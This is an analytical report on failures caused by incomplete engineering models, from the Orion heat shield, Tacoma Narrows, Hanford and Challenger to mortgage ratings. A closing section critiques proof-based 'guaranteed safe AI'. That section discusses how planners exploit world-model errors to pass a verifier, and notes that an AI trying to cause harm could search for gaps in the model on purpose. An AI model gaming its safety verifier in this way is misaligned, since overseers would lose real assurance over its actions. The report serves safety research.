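Near the end of the January meeting, the leader of the shield team presented evidence that did not depend on predicting cracks. It was a torch test of the composite structure underneath the Avcoat, meant to show that the capsule had some protection even if the shield failed locally. Camarda dismissed this as a desperate last resort. But a second layer that can survive the loss of the first is useful when nobody can calculate that loss, provided the test was realistic.

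An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director and a member of NASA's outside safety panel, had spent three months in 2024 reviewing the investigation and accepted NASA's account of the cause. *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision, NASA reviewer says agency is correct* reports that the team was sceptical at first, but that the depth of the testing and the openness of the engineers persuaded it. Camarda, who was unimpressed, said the reviewers had no money for their own tests or calculations, and that Hill had told them early on that the report would contain no dissenting opinions. If so, experienced people checked NASA's reasoning but added no new measurements.

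The January meeting lasted more than three hours, with outside critics and two reporters present, according to Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*. Camarda complained that Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, had opened the meeting by announcing that the decision was final. Isaacman said afterwards that he had "full confidence" in the shield (Berger 2026, *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?*).

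### Artemis II

Artemis II took off on 1 April 2026, flew around the Moon and splashed down safely on 10 April. Its capsule entered the atmosphere more steeply than Artemis I's and travelled a shorter distance through it. Reports differ on whether it still performed a skip. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) states that the new path omitted the skip, while Marín describes a softer double entry, which NASA called "lofted", with two less pronounced heating peaks.

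*Raumfahrt* (2026), a reprint of an Ars Technica article, reports that Hill described the results at a meeting of the safety panel. He said the shield had lost char in about nine places and called its condition "highly satisfying". NASA also counted nine in October. The distances below are from Hill, and the times are those Marín gives for the planned change.

| | Artemis I | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|
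| Maximum distance from entry to splashdown (nautical miles) | 4,800 | 1,775 |
| Time at high temperature (minutes) | 20 | 13 |
| Places where char broke away | 103 | 9 |

The shorter time fits NASA's explanation. If the shield took in the same total heat in 13 minutes instead of 20, the average heating rate was about 50% higher, which would have helped porous char form. However, a shorter range leaves fewer options if the weather at the landing site turns bad.

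### What one good flight can establish

A safe landing by itself is weak evidence of low risk. Both Artemis capsules came back intact, but a shield with a 50% chance of failing on each flight would also survive two flights one time in four. The number of damaged places is much more informative because it measures how the material behaved.

Camarda wrongly predicted that changing the path would do little to prevent breakage. The number of places with char loss fell by more than 90%. If the new shield was less permeable than the old one, as he claimed, the improvement is even stronger evidence that the path mattered.

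NASA's explanation also seems incomplete, given his figures for the first dip. If 40 to 45 per cent of all 103 losses had happened during that dip, removing every later loss would still have left more than 40. Only nine remained, so the new path probably reduced the early losses as well, in which case the lull between the dips cannot be the whole explanation. This inference is rough because his percentage covers only the medium and large chunks. Aircraft filmed the re-entry, and NASA (2026) expected the images to show when the pieces came off.

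The flight also supports the improved ground tests. In its first assessment, NASA reported that the shield's performance was consistent with the arc jet tests it had run after Artemis I. Those tests came before the flight, so this is a success, but it would be a stronger one if NASA had also published a predicted number of damaged places beforehand, since "consistent" could cover a wide range of outcomes.

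Camarda's complaint about the models still stands, however. NASA avoided the conditions that had caused most of the cracking without being able to calculate how a crack grows. This is a sensible way to use an incomplete model, as long as the flight stays near conditions that engineers have tested. The Inspector General had warned in 2024 that a new path might make the char loss worse or introduce new failures. Neither happened on this path, but nobody can predict from nine damaged places what would happen on a third path.

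In August 2026 NASA began taking samples from the Artemis II heat shield and X-raying its interior. It is also comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to measure how much material wore away. Researchers from NASA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have also used X-rays to watch heat shield material break down in real time. Previously they usually had only images from before and after, according to *X-Rays and AI Reveal How Spacecraft Heat Shields Burn in Real Time* (Tomaswick, 2026). A model of crack growth would need measurements of this kind.

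NASA does not plan to fly the Artemis II combination again. From Artemis III onwards the blocks will be more permeable, and Hill expects them to allow the long-range entry again without char loss. The evidence that permeable Avcoat resists cracking comes from small areas of the first shield and from arc-jet tests. No capsule has yet returned from the Moon with a shield made entirely of it.

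## What the cases share and where they differ

The two tables below compare nine models. The mortgage ratings and value-at-risk have separate rows because they failed in different ways.

| Case | What the model covered | What the tests covered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940 | Sag under traffic, with wind as a steady push | Earlier bridges under traffic | The air's response to the deck's movement |
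| Lockheed Electra, 1959–60 | Whirl flutter with sound engine mounts | Undamaged aircraft | A lower stiffness for a damaged mount |
| Hanford B reactor, 1944 | Neutron absorption by the materials built into the reactor | Conditions at or near zero power | Absorption by xenon-135 |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Tritium from lithium-6 | No full-scale explosion with this fuel | Tritium from lithium-7 |
| Challenger, 1986 | Movement of the joint and erosion of its O-rings | 24 flights, all at 53°F or warmer | The slow recovery of cold rubber |
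| London Millennium Bridge, 2000 | Footsteps on a floor that stays still | Wind, but no crowd | Walkers' response to a moving deck |
| Mortgage ratings, 2007–08 | Defaults linked by a correlation | Years of rising house prices | A national fall in prices, laxer lending, forced sales |
| Value-at-risk, 2007–08 | Daily losses, from recent volatility | The last 250 trading days | Sudden changes in volatility, forced sales |
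| Orion heat shield, 2022 | Gradual wearing away of Avcoat | Over 1,000 tests, with stronger heating than in flight | Pressure from trapped gas |

| Case | Who knew of it | What changed | First warning | Fit with "validated but incomplete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows | Aircraft engineers, for wings | A far more slender deck | Months of vertical waves | Good |
| Electra | Specialists, since 1938 | A mount weakened | The first of the two crashes | Poor: a wrong number |
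| Hanford | Physicists knew the isotope but not how strongly it absorbs | Much higher power | None | Good |
| Castle Bravo | Apparently nobody | A new fuel | None | Poor: not validated |
| Challenger | The manufacturer's own engineers | A launch near freezing | Damaged O-rings from 1981 | Partial |
| Millennium Bridge | Researchers in Japan and elsewhere | A very large crowd | None on this bridge | Fairly good |
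| Mortgage ratings | Some economists, by 1992 | Laxer lending, then falling prices | Losses on company debt in 2005 | Poor: not tested in a downturn |
| Value-at-risk | Academic researchers | A calm market became turbulent | A hedge fund's collapse in 1998 | Quite good |
| Orion | Disputed | Milder heating, less permeable blocks | A cracked sample in 2019, according to Camarda | Good, but weaker if Camarda is right |

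### Somebody usually knew

In six of the nine cases, someone had already described the missing cause or the neglected condition, but that knowledge would have helped much more in some cases than in others. Thiokol's engineers had measured the missing effect themselves. The designers in London could have found only descriptions of swaying footbridges, and the designers at Tacoma would still have needed a wind tunnel.

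Castle Bravo is the clearest exception, and Hanford is a partial one. The Silver Bridge over the Ohio River, which collapsed in 1967 after a single steel link cracked, is also an exception. US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse* quotes the official finding that the causes were stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue. When engineers designed the bridge in 1927, nobody knew to expect either in a bridge of that kind.

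Hindsight also makes this pattern look stronger than it is. After a failure, investigators know which mechanism to search for and can usually find an earlier paper on something similar. Before the failure, a designer has to pick that paper out from all the others, most of which describe effects that will never matter to the design.

Still, the pattern agrees with *Failed Bridges* (2010), a much larger collection of case studies, in which Scheer found hardly any failure that more detailed calculation would have prevented. Engineers had either never considered some possibility or had been grossly rash.

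### Conditions outside the tested range

All nine failures happened under conditions the tests had not covered. This is nearly true by definition, since tests that included the decisive condition would probably have revealed the problem. A more useful question is whether anyone could have seen at the time that the system had left its validated domain.

The cases differ in whether engineers could have recognized beforehand that they were outside the conditions their models had been tested for. At Tacoma Narrows they could, since the bridge's span-to-depth ratio was on the drawings. They could also have done so for Challenger, because everybody on the teleconference knew the temperature forecast. This was harder to recognize for Orion, whose flight looked like an easier case than the tests, and for London's Millennium Bridge, where nobody had treated the number of people on a moving deck as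 a condition to test.

The Electra is a partial exception because it flew at speeds and loads its designers had planned for, and the condition that changed was hidden inside an engine mount. Castle Bravo is also an exception, because there was no validated domain to leave.

### Small anomalies came first

Challenger had the most direct warnings, burnt O-rings from the same joints. Elsewhere the signs were less direct. For example, Tacoma's vertical waves had a different cause from the twisting that destroyed the bridge. No one recognised any warning at Hanford or Castle Bravo, or at the Millennium Bridge before its opening day.

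Anomalies are also common in systems that never fail. The engineer Henry Petroski described an example in American Scientist (2004). During the 1990s, many cable-stayed bridges, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck, had trouble with vibrating cables, which rain made worse. At China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, the cables swung up to 4 feet. Engineers added dampers, and by 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed dramatically. Petroski still thought that gaps in the theory could lead to a disaster. Had one happened, accounts of it would now describe the swinging cables as a warning that engineers ignored.

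### Feedback and thresholds

Feedback or a threshold helps explain why some of the missing mechanisms gave so little sign of their eventual size. Suppose wind or walkers cancel a fraction n of a structure's damping. If random gusts or footsteps keep disturbing it, the typical size of its sway is proportional to

1 / √(1 − n)

With half the damping gone, the sway is only about 1.4 times what it would otherwise be. It is about 3 times with 90 per cent gone and 10 times with 99 per cent gone. Once n passes 1, the sway keeps growing. An observer who watches only the size of the sway therefore sees little change until shortly before the threshold.

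The time a disturbed structure takes to settle gives an earlier signal, because it is proportional to 1/(1 − n), where n is the fraction of damping lost. Settling takes twice as long when half the damping is gone and ten times as long when 90 per cent is gone. The 1941 tests on a section of Tacoma's deck measured this kind of settling. So feedback does not always hide a problem, but the people responsible have to measure the right quantity.

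Tests can also give false reassurance when they stay below the threshold at which a failure begins. According to American Scientist, engineers tested the Solférino footbridge in Paris with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to reveal any tendency to vibrate. The bridge still swayed on its opening day. The dancers may have been too few, or dancing may not produce the sideways push that walking does.

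Forced selling in a financial crisis is another feedback. At Hanford, however, the loss of neutrons rose smoothly with power. At the power where a xenon nucleus is as likely to capture a neutron as to decay, the loss is 0.03 neutrons per fission. At a hundredth of that power, it is about 0.0006, a fiftieth as much. A careful enough measurement could have detected this small loss and pointed to the larger one. The error at Castle Bravo can also be explained without any special feedback, because the bomb produced much more fuel than its designers had counted.

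### Sibly and Walker's argument

The best-known attempt to find a general pattern comes from Paul Sibly, who wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of London on predicting structural failures, and his adviser, Alastair Walker. In 1977 they argued that large bridges tend to fail when engineers extend a successful design:

1. A type of bridge succeeds, and designers repeat it with longer spans or more slender parts.
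2. Some effect that hardly mattered in the early bridges becomes more important as the proportions change.
3. By then designers have forgotten the assumptions behind their method and the range in which it holds.
4. Someone extends the method once more, and the formerly minor effect decides what happens.

The engineers in this account provide all the strength the accepted method requires. Their structures fail because of what Sibly and Walker called "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

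The idea that size can change which effect matters is much older. A 2006 American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) article on failure patterns cites Galileo's stories of large ships and obelisks that broke up although their builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller ones that held. Doubling every dimension of a stone beam multiplies its weight by eight but its cross-sectional area by only four, so the stress from its own weight doubles. If a beam's weight uses up a tenth of its strength, a copy ten times as large will be at the point of breaking under its own weight.

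Sibly's thesis studied the first four bridges below and discussed Milford Haven briefly.

| Bridge | Year of failure | Type | Years since the previous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | – |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Truss | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension | 33 |
| Milford Haven, Wales | 1970 | Steel box girder | 30 |

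The argument fits Tacoma very well. It also fits the Dee bridge, whose girders spanned almost 100 feet when builders rarely cast beams longer than about 30 feet. The inspector disliked the design but virtually admitted to approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

The Quebec Bridge fits this pattern less well, because its span was only about 5 per cent longer than that of the Forth Bridge in Scotland, the leading example of its type. But Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* reproduces a persuasive comment arguing that the bridge still went beyond experience, because engineers had applied rules proved on ordinary columns to enormous ones without any experiment. The royal commission also found disorganised supervision by a consulting engineer who never visited the site.

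The Tay bridge is a poor example of omitted physics. None of its spans exceeded contemporary experience, and its designer, Thomas Bouch, accounted for wind but underestimated it. The maximum force he assumed may have been barely a fifth of the force on the night the bridge fell. The head of the inquiry also called the bridge badly built and badly maintained.

### The 30-year cycle

Sibly and Walker noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart. They said this might be coincidence, but suggested that one generation of engineers might not be passing on what it knew to the next. In 1993 Petroski extended the pattern and speculated that another failure was due around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge.

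The predicted collapse of a cable-stayed bridge in 2000 did not happen. In 2004 Petroski argued in American Scientist that the Solférino and Millennium footbridges had fulfilled the prediction, because designers had again used a routine method in conditions where an effect it neglected mattered. He said the next test of the pattern would come in about 2030. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Discover magazine suggested that the expected disaster might have come seven years late. The original prediction was bold, but it is close to unfalsifiable if two closed footbridges or a collapse in 2007 can also satisfy it.

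The regular dates of these five bridge failures are weaker evidence of a pattern than they seem. If three failures fell at random between those of 1847 and 1970, all four gaps would lie between 28 and 33 years less than once in a thousand tries. But that calculation leaves out the other large bridges that collapsed in the same period, including the Silver Bridge and Melbourne's West Gate Bridge, and anyone choosing from a long list of collapses can find some that are evenly spaced.

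The generational explanation has problems too. Engineers retire every year, so there is no obvious reason for the whole profession to forget something on the same schedule. And Firth's *Learning from history* describes the type that failed in 1970, the steel box girder, as a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly during the 1960s.

Sibly and Walker's account of how a design outgrows its method can be right even if the timing is a coincidence, and Tacoma is good evidence for it. But the account doesn't cover Hanford or Castle Bravo. Both were the first of their kind or close to it, so no long run of successes had made anybody complacent.

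### How often models leave something out

To estimate how often trusted models omit something important, it is better to take a large group of models, whether or not they failed, and check them later. We cannot estimate this from a list of disasters.

The best-known figure comes from groundwater studies. A groundwater model starts from a "conceptual model", a description of where the water is, what it flows through and what drives it. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, defined a surprise as new data that invalidates the prevailing conceptual model, and reported surprises in 20 to 30 per cent of model analyses.

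Bredehoeft called the data behind this range limited, and the range does not transfer easily to bridges or rockets. Groundwater modellers have to infer what lies between scattered boreholes, whereas engineers choose the materials and shape of a bridge. A surprise is also not a disaster, and he did not think the problem made models unusable. But the count can include only surprises that somebody found, so it misses any wrong model on which nobody collects new data.

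Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz cite a review of five groundwater models that researchers had revisited years later. None had predicted the future accurately. Some were based on a mistaken understanding of the groundwater system, and in other cases conditions had changed in ways the modellers did not foresee.

One such check distinguishes a wrong input from a possible omission unusually well. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, compared predicted water levels with observed ones. On average, the forecast was off because the modellers had assumed the wrong amount of pumping. But the largest errors in water level were not in the same places as the largest errors in pumping, so pumping could not explain all of the error. Konikow suggested that treating a three-dimensional system as two-dimensional, or leaving out the sinking of the land, may also have contributed.

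### Did better theory stop bridges from falling?

Bridges seem to have a better record, with many falling in the nineteenth century and few falling now. *Learning from other fields*, a set of slides published by the computing association USENIX, states that a quarter of iron truss railway bridges failed in the 1800s. The slide gives no source.

The engineer George Vose wrote in *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887) that at least forty bridges fell in the United States every year. This count does not support the claim about a quarter of truss bridges, because calculating a failure rate would also require the number of bridges then standing.

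Vose thought that efficient inspection would easily have caught nearly all the defects. He did not blame missing theory either, since he thought the safety of a bridge was usually "a matter of fact and of arithmetic". Dishonest firms sold weak bridges to officials who knew nothing about bridges, and no law prevented it. If he was right, much of the later improvement probably came from inspection, regulation and better materials.

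The timing of the failures is another reason not to give theory most of the credit. *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* notes that some of the most significant bridge failures in history happened between the 1840s and the 1930s, when analysis was advancing steadily.

Modern counts have problems too. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses an American database run by New York State, which lists many failures in New York, probably because officials there reported them more diligently. The worst year by far was 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri flooded. Utne Reader's *“Good Enough” Bridges Aren’t Good Enough* points out that major failures are uncommon today. The rate has very probably fallen a lot since Vose's time, but these figures do not show by how much, or how much of the fall is due to better models.

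### Cases chosen because they failed

This report includes all nine models because each was involved in a failure, so they are useful for studying how an omission can cause a failure but almost no help in estimating how often that happens.

Studying only failures makes warning signs look more reliable than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 systems in every 10,000 fail, that 9 of those 10 show anomalies beforehand, and that a fifth of the sound systems show anomalies too. Someone who studies only the failures finds that 90 per cent had anomalies. But 1,998 sound systems had them as well, so only about one system in 220 with an anomaly goes on to fail. An anomaly is still worth investigating, because a system that has one is more than four times as likely to fail as the average system. The managers who discussed Challenger's O-rings made a related mistake when they compared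 temperatures only among the flights with damage.

A successful system may also have the same gap in its model as a failed one, because a missing mechanism does no harm until conditions bring it into play. Vose wrote that hundreds of American bridges were standing only because they had never received the load that might come at any time. He described one that an engineer had refused to supervise because the design was unsafe. The county commissioners built it anyway and cited the fact that it was still standing as proof that the engineer had been wrong.

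Even failures were recorded selectively. Vose noted that when an iron bridge in Illinois dropped three empty coal cars into a river in 1879, nobody was hurt and the event drew no comment. The omissions in these nine cases are therefore a small and unrepresentative share of all such omissions, and most of the others have probably done no damage.

### Can anyone prove a model true?

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that no amount of testing can rule out an omission from a model. The paper used "verifying" a model to mean showing that it is true. Its main examples were computer models that officials used to judge the safety of waste sites, including a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada.

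The first premise is that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. Mathematics is closed, but an aquifer is not, because its modeller has incomplete measurements and relies on background assumptions that may not hold.

A correct prediction does not prove the model behind it, because a different model could have made the same prediction. Suppose an author says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding the author at home does not prove that it is raining. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that evidence can only partly confirm a model. They thought the same was true of many economic and artificial intelligence models.

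The same example illustrates an omission. This time it rains and the author is out because their mother has died. The original statement described the author's plans honestly but incompletely.

Some researchers agreed with the argument and others opposed it. In *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) had already called validation "a futile objective", though they considered models valuable. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists described validation as essential and others as impossible.

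As logic, the argument is sound. The trouble is that it applies equally to the beam formula and to a mortgage rating, so it cannot help an engineer decide which of them to trust. Engineers usually ask only for accuracy in a model's intended uses, which Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) give as a common standard for validation. A model can meet that standard despite its omissions. Nordstrom (2012), in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, gives the example of a chemical model that was inadequate in many ways but worked well for one question about dissolved limestone in a shallow Pennsylvania aquifer. (Nordstrom still objects to the word "validation" and would call this a successful test.)

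Oreskes and colleagues had considered a version of this reply, the hydrologist C. F. Tsang's proposal to validate a model for a particular process, site and range of conditions. They answered that several models would still fit the same data, and that whoever sets the standard of accuracy can relax it until the model passes. Something like this happened before Challenger's launch, when a manager interpreted the booster's temperature limit as applying to the average temperature of the fuel.

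The engineers' reply seems right within the range of the tests. Deflection theory omits flutter, but designers still use it, with good reason, to calculate how a bridge sags. Outside that range, nobody has measured whether the model is accurate enough for its purpose. The practical demand that Oreskes and colleagues make is more useful here than their logical argument. They write that where public safety is at stake, the modeller must show how closely the model matches the world and where it stops matching.

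However, modellers can only describe the limits they have thought of. At Tacoma, a statement of the model's limits might well have included the ratio of span to depth, but it would probably not have mentioned how the air responds when the deck moves.

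## What a safety proof for an AI's action is worth if the model is incomplete

Some AI researchers want powerful AI systems to act only after a program has proved that the action is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out the general scheme and named it. As with any formal verification, such a proof can miss hazards that its model omits.

### World model, specification and verifier

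The scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether an action meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check. The AI can remain a black box, because nothing it proposes takes effect until the verifier approves it. The guarantee may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

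Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also say that about 25 per cent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that deeper theory cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent. That probably gives theory too much credit, as Vose's account of bridge failures suggests.

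They rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested on whether it takes scientists' own models seriously |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the basic laws of physics |
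| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

"Sound" at Level 4 means roughly that the simplified model allows for everything the detailed physics could do. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers build by hand to reach Level 4 or 5, which seems too generous. Deflection theory, for example, belongs at Level 3 at best. Engineers built it by hand and experts reviewed its use at Tacoma, but nobody had proved it was a sound simplification of physics, and it was not sound for a deck in the wind.

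Their definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The verifier cannot check this because it has only the model to work from.

### A proof that a bridge may stay open

Suppose an AI system manages traffic on a bridge like the one at Tacoma, and its world model is the one the designers used in 1938.

1. The forecast is for wind of up to 50 miles an hour. The AI system proposes to keep the bridge open.
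2. In the world model, wind is a steady sideways push that rises with the square of its speed. The designers allowed for 120 miles an hour.
3. The safety specification requires the push to stay below half of what the designers allowed for.
4. The verifier calculates (50/120)², which is about 0.17. The push stays below half the limit at every wind speed up to 50, so it approves the action.

Every step of this proof is correct, but flutter destroyed the real bridge in a weaker wind. What the verifier proved was a conditional statement:

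if the world behaves as the model describes, the action is safe

The proof is sound, and the action is still harmful, because the "if" is false.

A better specification might have helped. If someone had asked for a guarantee that the road never tilts by more than 5 degrees, they could not have stated it in Melan's equation, which has no term for twisting. Trying to do so would have shown that the model was too simple, which is an advantage of having to write specifications down. But someone would have had to think of tilting first, and until its last morning the bridge had only moved up and down.

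### The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. They give a simple example in a footnote. Suppose a task takes n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier has proved the whole task safe according to the model, the task is really safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The proof holds as long as the model is right at every step. The chance of that is at least 1 − ε for one step, (1 − ε)² for two, and (1 − ε)ⁿ for n.

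| ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.00001 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

If a model is right 99.9 per cent of the time at each step, a safety proof that relies on it can guarantee only a 0.37 probability of safety over 1,000 steps. To guarantee 0.99, the model's error rate per step, ε, has to be about one in 100,000.

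These figures are lower bounds on the chance of safety. The true chance may be much higher, because most of a model's errors do no harm. Deflection theory, for example, was slightly inaccurate for every bridge designed with it, usually without harm.

The formula also requires ε to apply at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, and errors at different steps could be related in any way, the probability that the model is right at every step is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − nε, which is zero when ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000.

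The chance of error from an omitted mechanism depends on the operating conditions, so it can't be treated as a small constant ε. The Hanford calculation would have held for any number of steps near zero power, but it failed within hours once the operators raised the power. ε was close to zero at low power and close to one at high power. The number of steps therefore matters less than whether any of them takes the system into new conditions.

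### Where ε could come from

The obvious way to estimate ε is to compare the model with measurements. If a model makes no errors in N independent trials, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/N. Showing that ε is below 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 0.00001 takes about 300,000.

The rule works only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. If the 1,000 or more tests of Orion's heat shield materials had all been representative and free of failures, the rule would have given a chance of trouble below 0.3 per cent. The shield lost char on its first flight back from the Moon.

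Dalrymple and colleagues make this point about testing AI systems. They write that a million safe miles by a driverless car is evidence about further miles of the same kind, but it may stop being good evidence if other drivers start behaving more aggressively around such cars. They add that powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. They therefore favor using world models over relying on tests. But someone has to establish that the world model is accurate, and if they do so by testing it, those tests have the same limitation.

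Track records could also supply a value for ε, but Bredehoeft's rate of surprises in groundwater studies applies to whole models, and converting it into a rate per step for a power grid would be a wild guess. Experts could instead state a value based on their own judgement, but the engineers who approved Moisseiff's plans would have stated a very small one.

Physical understanding can sometimes bound the effect of a mechanism that a model omits. At Hanford, a physicist could have bounded how many neutrons would be lost to xenon without measuring how strongly xenon absorbs them. Such a bound covers only a mechanism someone has identified, and it doesn't give the probability that the model omits another.

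### Searching for plans that pass

An AI planner may make this worse. An engineer usually proposes a few designs, most of them close to ones that have worked, whereas a planner may test thousands of actions in the model and keep the one that scores best. An action can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

In a hypothetical case, a planner generates 100,000 plans, of which 100 safely meet a demanding target. The model passes all 100, and wrongly passes one in 500 of the rest. It classifies about 99.8 per cent of the plans correctly, yet about 200 of the 300 that pass are mistakes. If the target were easier and 10,000 plans safely met it, fewer than 2 per cent of the plans that pass would be mistakes. Searching for plans that pass therefore selects a larger share of mistakes when the task is harder.

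Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this in small simulated tasks. In one, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that a learned world model rates best, generates 300 more like them, and repeats this 30 times. After every round, they ran the planner's current plan to see whether it really worked.

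The plan succeeded on 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though its score under the model kept improving. By round 30, the planner had replaced working plans with failing ones on about half of the problems it had solved at some point.

The model's ratings separated plans that worked from plans that failed barely better than chance. Keeping every action within the range of the training data didn't solve the problem. On the two-room task it cut the share of lost solutions from 52 to 37 per cent, and on a task with a robot arm and a cube it made no difference, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model got wrong. A validated domain that lists acceptable values for each action separately would have the same gap.

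Tian and colleagues found this exploitation in 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In those seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. They partly fixed the problem by penalising plans whose actions don't match the movements the model predicts, which raised success on the two-room task from 39 to 76 per cent.

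Other recent work describes the same behaviour. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that planners often propose actions unlike those in the training data. These actions take the model into unfamiliar situations, where small errors accumulate. *SAFER* (2026), on driverless cars, describes planners as tending to select a model's errors in regions where it had no training.

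There is a theoretical result as well. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if there are two strategies that it ranks in the wrong order. Write J for the real value of a strategy and Ĵ for its value according to the model. Then the model is exploitable if, for some strategies A and B,

J(A) > J(B) but Ĵ(B) > Ĵ(A)

If the planner may choose from a large enough set of strategies, practically every model that ranks them differently from reality can be exploited. One wrongly ranked pair is enough, and the two strategies may be nearly equal in value, so the result is less serious than it sounds. The same work derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

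None of these experiments involved a verifier or a safety proof. They used learned simulators, which are at Level 1 on the scale of world models. On the two-room task, the planner exploited wrong position labels in the training data, an error closer to a bad measurement than to an omitted mechanism. An audited model built from physics should contain fewer such errors, but it is unknown whether a search would find the ones that remain.

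The engineering cases suggest that an AI planner could exploit gaps in its world model. A planner told to save steel, with deflection theory as its world model, would remove a bridge's stiffening, as Moisseiff did by hand. The closest precedent is the mortgage ratings, which some bankers gamed with optimisation programs. An AI system trying to cause harm could also search for the model's gaps on purpose.

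### Narrow tasks, known surroundings, short horizons

The case for guaranteed safety is much stronger when the task is small. Dalrymple and colleagues list modest goals such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a given place or for a limited time. Proving that a synthesiser will not make listed sequences does not require a model of the human body.

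A safety proof is also more reliable when engineers control the surroundings. They have more control over what is on a chip than over how air moves around a bridge. Even so, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

When ε is 0.001, the verifier can raise the floor from 0.37 to 0.99 by approving an action for ten steps instead of 1,000 and then checking again. The shorter task also gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong. Shortening tasks helps with systems that fail slowly, like the Hanford reactor, but not with a one-step task like Castle Bravo.

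### Is everyday physics known well enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro make the most ambitious claims for this approach in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that only proof can assure people of control over AI, because however intelligent a system becomes, "it can't do what is provably impossible". They write that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems, and they want DNA synthesisers and drones to be unable to operate without a safety proof.

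Part of their argument relies on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if no proof of safety exists, there must be a way to violate safety, and a powerful enough AI may find it. But the theorem covers only situations that fit the axioms. If the axioms describe wind as a steady push, they leave out flutter, and the proof of safety exists even though a real bridge deck can flutter.

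In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has symbols that match the physical world closely enough to give strong guarantees about it. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally checked that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data an accurate enough model would need. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

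Omohundro replied that physicists already have complete laws for everyday conditions, in general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics, and that engineers have precise models of fluids, solids and circuits based on those laws. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument for world models at Level 4.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that a safety proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised." The nine cases are a good answer to that worry because none of them involved a revision of physics. Newton's laws are enough to explain flutter, and xenon-135, lithium-7, cold rubber and trapped gas all obeyed known physics.

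For the same reason, Omohundro's reply doesn't deal with omissions. The models left out what mattered even though the laws were known or no new ones were needed. The designers at Tacoma knew the laws that govern air and steel but did not include the air's response to a moving deck. Nobody at Hanford could work out from known laws how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons; physicists had to measure it. The models of the Millennium Bridge and the mortgage market left out how people behave, which nobody derives from particle physics.

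Omohundro also pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate a system in full. His example is a weight on a spring. From the equation

m a + k q = 0

anyone can prove that the total energy stays constant, which limits the motion arbitrarily far into the future. The mathematics is right, and for many systems this is a far better method than simulation. But it is the vibration equation without its damping term, c v. In a wind that makes c negative, the energy grows, and the proved limit on the motion fails.

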